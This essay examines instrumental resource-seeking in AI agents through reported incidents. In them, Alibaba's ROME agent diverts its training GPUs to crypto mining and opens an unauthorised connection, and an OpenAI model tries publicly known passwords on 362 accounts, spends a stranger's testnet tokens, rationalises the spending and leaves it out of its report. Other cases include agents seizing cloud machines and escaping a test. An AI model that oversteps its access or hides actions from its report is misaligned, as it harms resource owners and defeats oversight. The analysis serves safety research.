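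Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall alerted the team to suspicious traffic from the servers training ROME. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform long calculations to earn digital coins. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the times of the alerts with their training records, they found that the traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code.

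The team concluded that ROME had diverted graphics processors from its own training to mining. ROME had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Its instructions had not mentioned either action, and its tasks did not require them.

ROME took processing power from its own developers. IBTimes Singapore's *Alibaba Built an AI to Write Code* suggested that ROME had apparently reasoned that more computing resources and money would help it do its job, and called mining a "rational move" from its perspective. The developers' account of the incident doesn't mention any such reasoning.

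Omohundro's chess robot would seek money partly because money can buy computing power. ROME already had computing power and used some of it to mine cryptocurrency. Mining would make sense as a means to an end if ROME could spend the coins on something that helped it complete its tasks, but the developers don't describe it spending anything. They call the mining an "instrumental side effect" of using tools under RL, which is confusing because "instrumental" implies that the mining served a goal, and a side effect needn't serve one.

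Training could have reinforced the mining by chance. Suppose ROME completes half its tasks whether or not it mines, and it mines in ten episodes. It has about a 5.5% chance of succeeding in at least eight of them, and training might then reinforce mining as if it had helped. If ROME tried a thousand different useless actions ten times each, about 55 would look helpful in this way. Most of these chance associations would disappear with more training, which might also explain why the mining came and went.

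Another possibility is that ROME was imitating its training data. The team drew tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories and from terminal sessions posted on developer forums. They also trained ROME on about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of recorded behaviour from stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude. Mining programs are common in public code, so ROME may have learned that people run them on machines with powerful processors. It would then resemble the agent that kept collecting keys when there were few chests to open. In describing the incident, the developers don't say whether they looked for mining programs in the training material.

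The matching times make it unlikely that an intruder was working separately from ROME, but they don't rule out outside interference. ROME might have installed an infected program during an ordinary coding task, which would have started the mining during that episode. Chang (2026), in *China sounds alarm over AI 'skills' that evade guard rails*, reported an official Chinese warning about malicious add-ons for AI agents that trick users into running mining software. The warning came later and concerned other agents, so it shows only that this kind of infection is plausible. ROME's developers knew of the risk, because after the incident they planted malicious files in practice tasks to teach the agent to avoid them.

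The developers don't say who received the coins, which would help show whether ROME planned the mining. Planning would be very unlikely if the coins went to a stranger, since a copied script or an infected program would probably have sent them there. It would be easier to believe if ROME had set up its own wallet and kept the key. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* and the IBTimes Singapore coverage both relied on the developers' report, so neither is an independent check. On the published evidence, imitation, accidental reinforcement and an infected program all seem more likely than a plan to make money.

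### A fee paid from somebody else's wallet

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model spent tokens from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet because it needed them to finish its task. OpenAI disclosed the case in October, and several news organisations quoted its incident report.

OpenAI had asked the model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and get its contracts (small programs on a shared network) working on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network. Publishing a contract there requires a small fee in tokens that have no market value. According to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, OpenAI allowed the model to publish contracts if it couldn't find existing ones. But OpenAI gave the model no tokens and no permission to spend any it found.

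The model tried to get free tokens from services for developers and failed. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that it then checked 362 accounts with publicly known passwords and found one with enough tokens to pay the fee. The model used that account, finished the task and left the spending out of its final report.

This fits the early argument much better than the mining does. The model needed money for its goal, looked for an acceptable way to get it, and turned to somebody else's when that failed. It was adapting to an obstacle, since it searched for these accounts only after it had failed to get free tokens, and it checked whether each one held enough. Habit might also explain part of this, because the passwords were ones that developers commonly use. OpenAI could test this by repeating the task with a funded wallet. If the model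 turned to other people's tokens only to pay the fee, it should then leave them alone.

Unlike Omohundro's robot, the model had something like a scruple. Its written reasoning asked whether using the funds was ethical, then described them as "effectively abandoned" and worthless, according to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*. Suppose that finishing the task is worth 1 to a model, and that it subtracts 100 times the harm it expects to cause, so that its score is

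$$1 - 100h.$$

It will then refuse to cause a harm $h$ of even 0.02. But if it judges the harm to be zero, the penalty is also zero, even with a multiplier of a million. A fixed penalty of 2 for spending without permission would still prevent the theft. OpenAI similarly concluded that a model can substitute its own judgement about harm for the owner's permission. However, a model's written reasoning does not always show why it acts, and the model may have produced a justification after it was already set on using the wallet.

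The omission from its final report resembles the concealment in the early scenarios. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* says that the model hid what it had done. Tom's Hardware suggests that it may have seen no need to explain the spending after justifying it to itself. The omission alone can't show which explanation is right, but the model wrote its reasoning in logs that OpenAI could read, which would be careless in an AI with a long-term secret plan.

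Even so, OpenAI took 91 days to notice the spending, which it found on 25 September in an audit of earlier runs. If a task appears to have gone well, a developer can evidently fail to notice for months that an agent took a small amount of money, even with a full record of it.

### How the two agents compare with the chess robot

AlphaZero fully met only two of the six conditions drawn from the early predictions. ROME and the wallet model come closer:

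| Condition | ROME | Wallet model |
|---|---|---|
| Its goal concerns the world beyond a game | Partly, because it worked on real software but training scored only the results of its tasks | Yes, it had to publish contracts on a network that other people use |
| It has a model of that world, including its own hardware | Probably, though it may not have known that it was using its own training processors | Yes for money, because it knew that it needed tokens and where to look; its knowledge of its hardware didn't matter here |
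| It has actions that reach that world | Yes | Yes |
| Its horizon is long enough for resources to pay off | Doubtful, because coins would have had to become useful before the task ended | Yes, because it could spend the tokens at once |
| More resources would help it | No sign that coins did | Yes, up to the amount of the fee |
| Nothing in its goal or training counts against taking them | Unclear, though the team added examples of safe behaviour only after the incident | No, it lacked permission and questioned whether the spending was ethical |

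The wallet model took the tokens even though it didn't meet the last condition. That condition was too simple, because an objection to taking resources stops an agent only if the objection is strong enough and the agent thinks it applies. The chess program with an aversion to taking computers without permission took them anyway when enough games depended on it. The wallet model had much less to gain, but it persuaded itself that nobody would lose anything, so its objection didn't stop it.

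ROME provides weaker support for the predictions. It could get money and processors, and it misused the processors, but the evidence is poorest for the two conditions that would give it a reason to do so.

### Other cases, and how to check them

In July 2026, OpenAI agents gained control of part of the company's own cloud computers while trying to complete cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also ran code on computing capacity rented by a customer of another company, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*. In a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an OpenAI model registered accounts with outside services and reused a credential it had found. OpenAI says the instructions didn't make clear how the model could use the internet, which may have contributed.

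Processors and accounts are resources in the early writers' sense, and in each of these cases the agents were trying to complete an assigned test. The four incidents in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) concerned financial, medical and government data. Data can also help an agent, but these incidents are less direct evidence about money and computers.

Outsiders have checked some of OpenAI's cases. When its agents left about 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published their findings. The wallet payment is harder to check. Anyone can read the transactions on Sepolia, but OpenAI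 has withheld the wallet's address and the amount, according to Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*, and nobody has identified the owner. The public evidence for the payment therefore comes from OpenAI, which had little reason to invent an embarrassing incident but chose which details to release.

It is also hard to say how common such behaviour is. Grigera Naón reported that OpenAI's public list contained 19 incidents of various kinds by mid-October. That would be about one in 530 runs if they came from 10,000 runs, or about one in 530,000 if they came from ten million. A list of incidents also leaves out every run in which a model needed money, had none and said so. The wallet case therefore shows that a capable agent can take resources as a means to its task, but not how likely it is to do so.

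### Taking enough and taking everything

The wallet model took only enough tokens to pay a fee, whereas Bostrom's resource-collecting agent never stops. This is partly because their goals differ. Once the wallet model could pay the fee, more money wouldn't have helped with its task, while a chess robot can use any extra money to win more games. But Bostrom's AI with the limited goal of making 32 paperclips also kept acquiring resources, to be more certain of success. The wallet model could have taken extra tokens for the same reason, in case its first attempt to publish a contract failed.

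None of the reports describes the wallet model building up a reserve. This is some evidence against the idea that any goal-directed agent will behave like Bostrom's, but the model had little opportunity to save. Protos says that the wallet contained just enough for the fee. Once the contracts were working, the model had no later task to save for, like AlphaZero at the end of a game.

Mining, by contrast, has no natural stopping point, since every extra hour brings in more coins. But to use the coins after an episode ended, ROME would have needed to keep a record that it could find in a later episode. Its developers don't report that the mining grew over time, or that ROME used its earnings to get more processors.

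Reinvesting the earnings might not have led to unlimited growth anyway. Suppose an agent has $n$ stolen processors and uses all its income from mining to rent more. If a processor earns a fraction $r$ of what it costs to rent one, and $r$ is less than 1, the total number of processors approaches

$$\frac{n}{1-r}.$$

With ten stolen processors and $r = 0.6$, the number of processors levels off at 25. If $r$ is above 1, it keeps growing until processors become scarce or mining becomes less profitable. An agent with a lower return would have to keep stealing processors or find better-paid work to expand further.

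A better test would give an agent an open-ended goal, such as earning as much as possible in a simulated economy, and let it keep its money and notes between sessions. Researchers could then see whether it kept acquiring resources after it had enough for its current work, and whether it used them to get more. They would also need to vary the difficulty of its tasks, because an agent that takes only what its task requires may still take a great deal if the task is hard. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the Riemann hypothesis machine also had a limited task, and it used the whole solar system.
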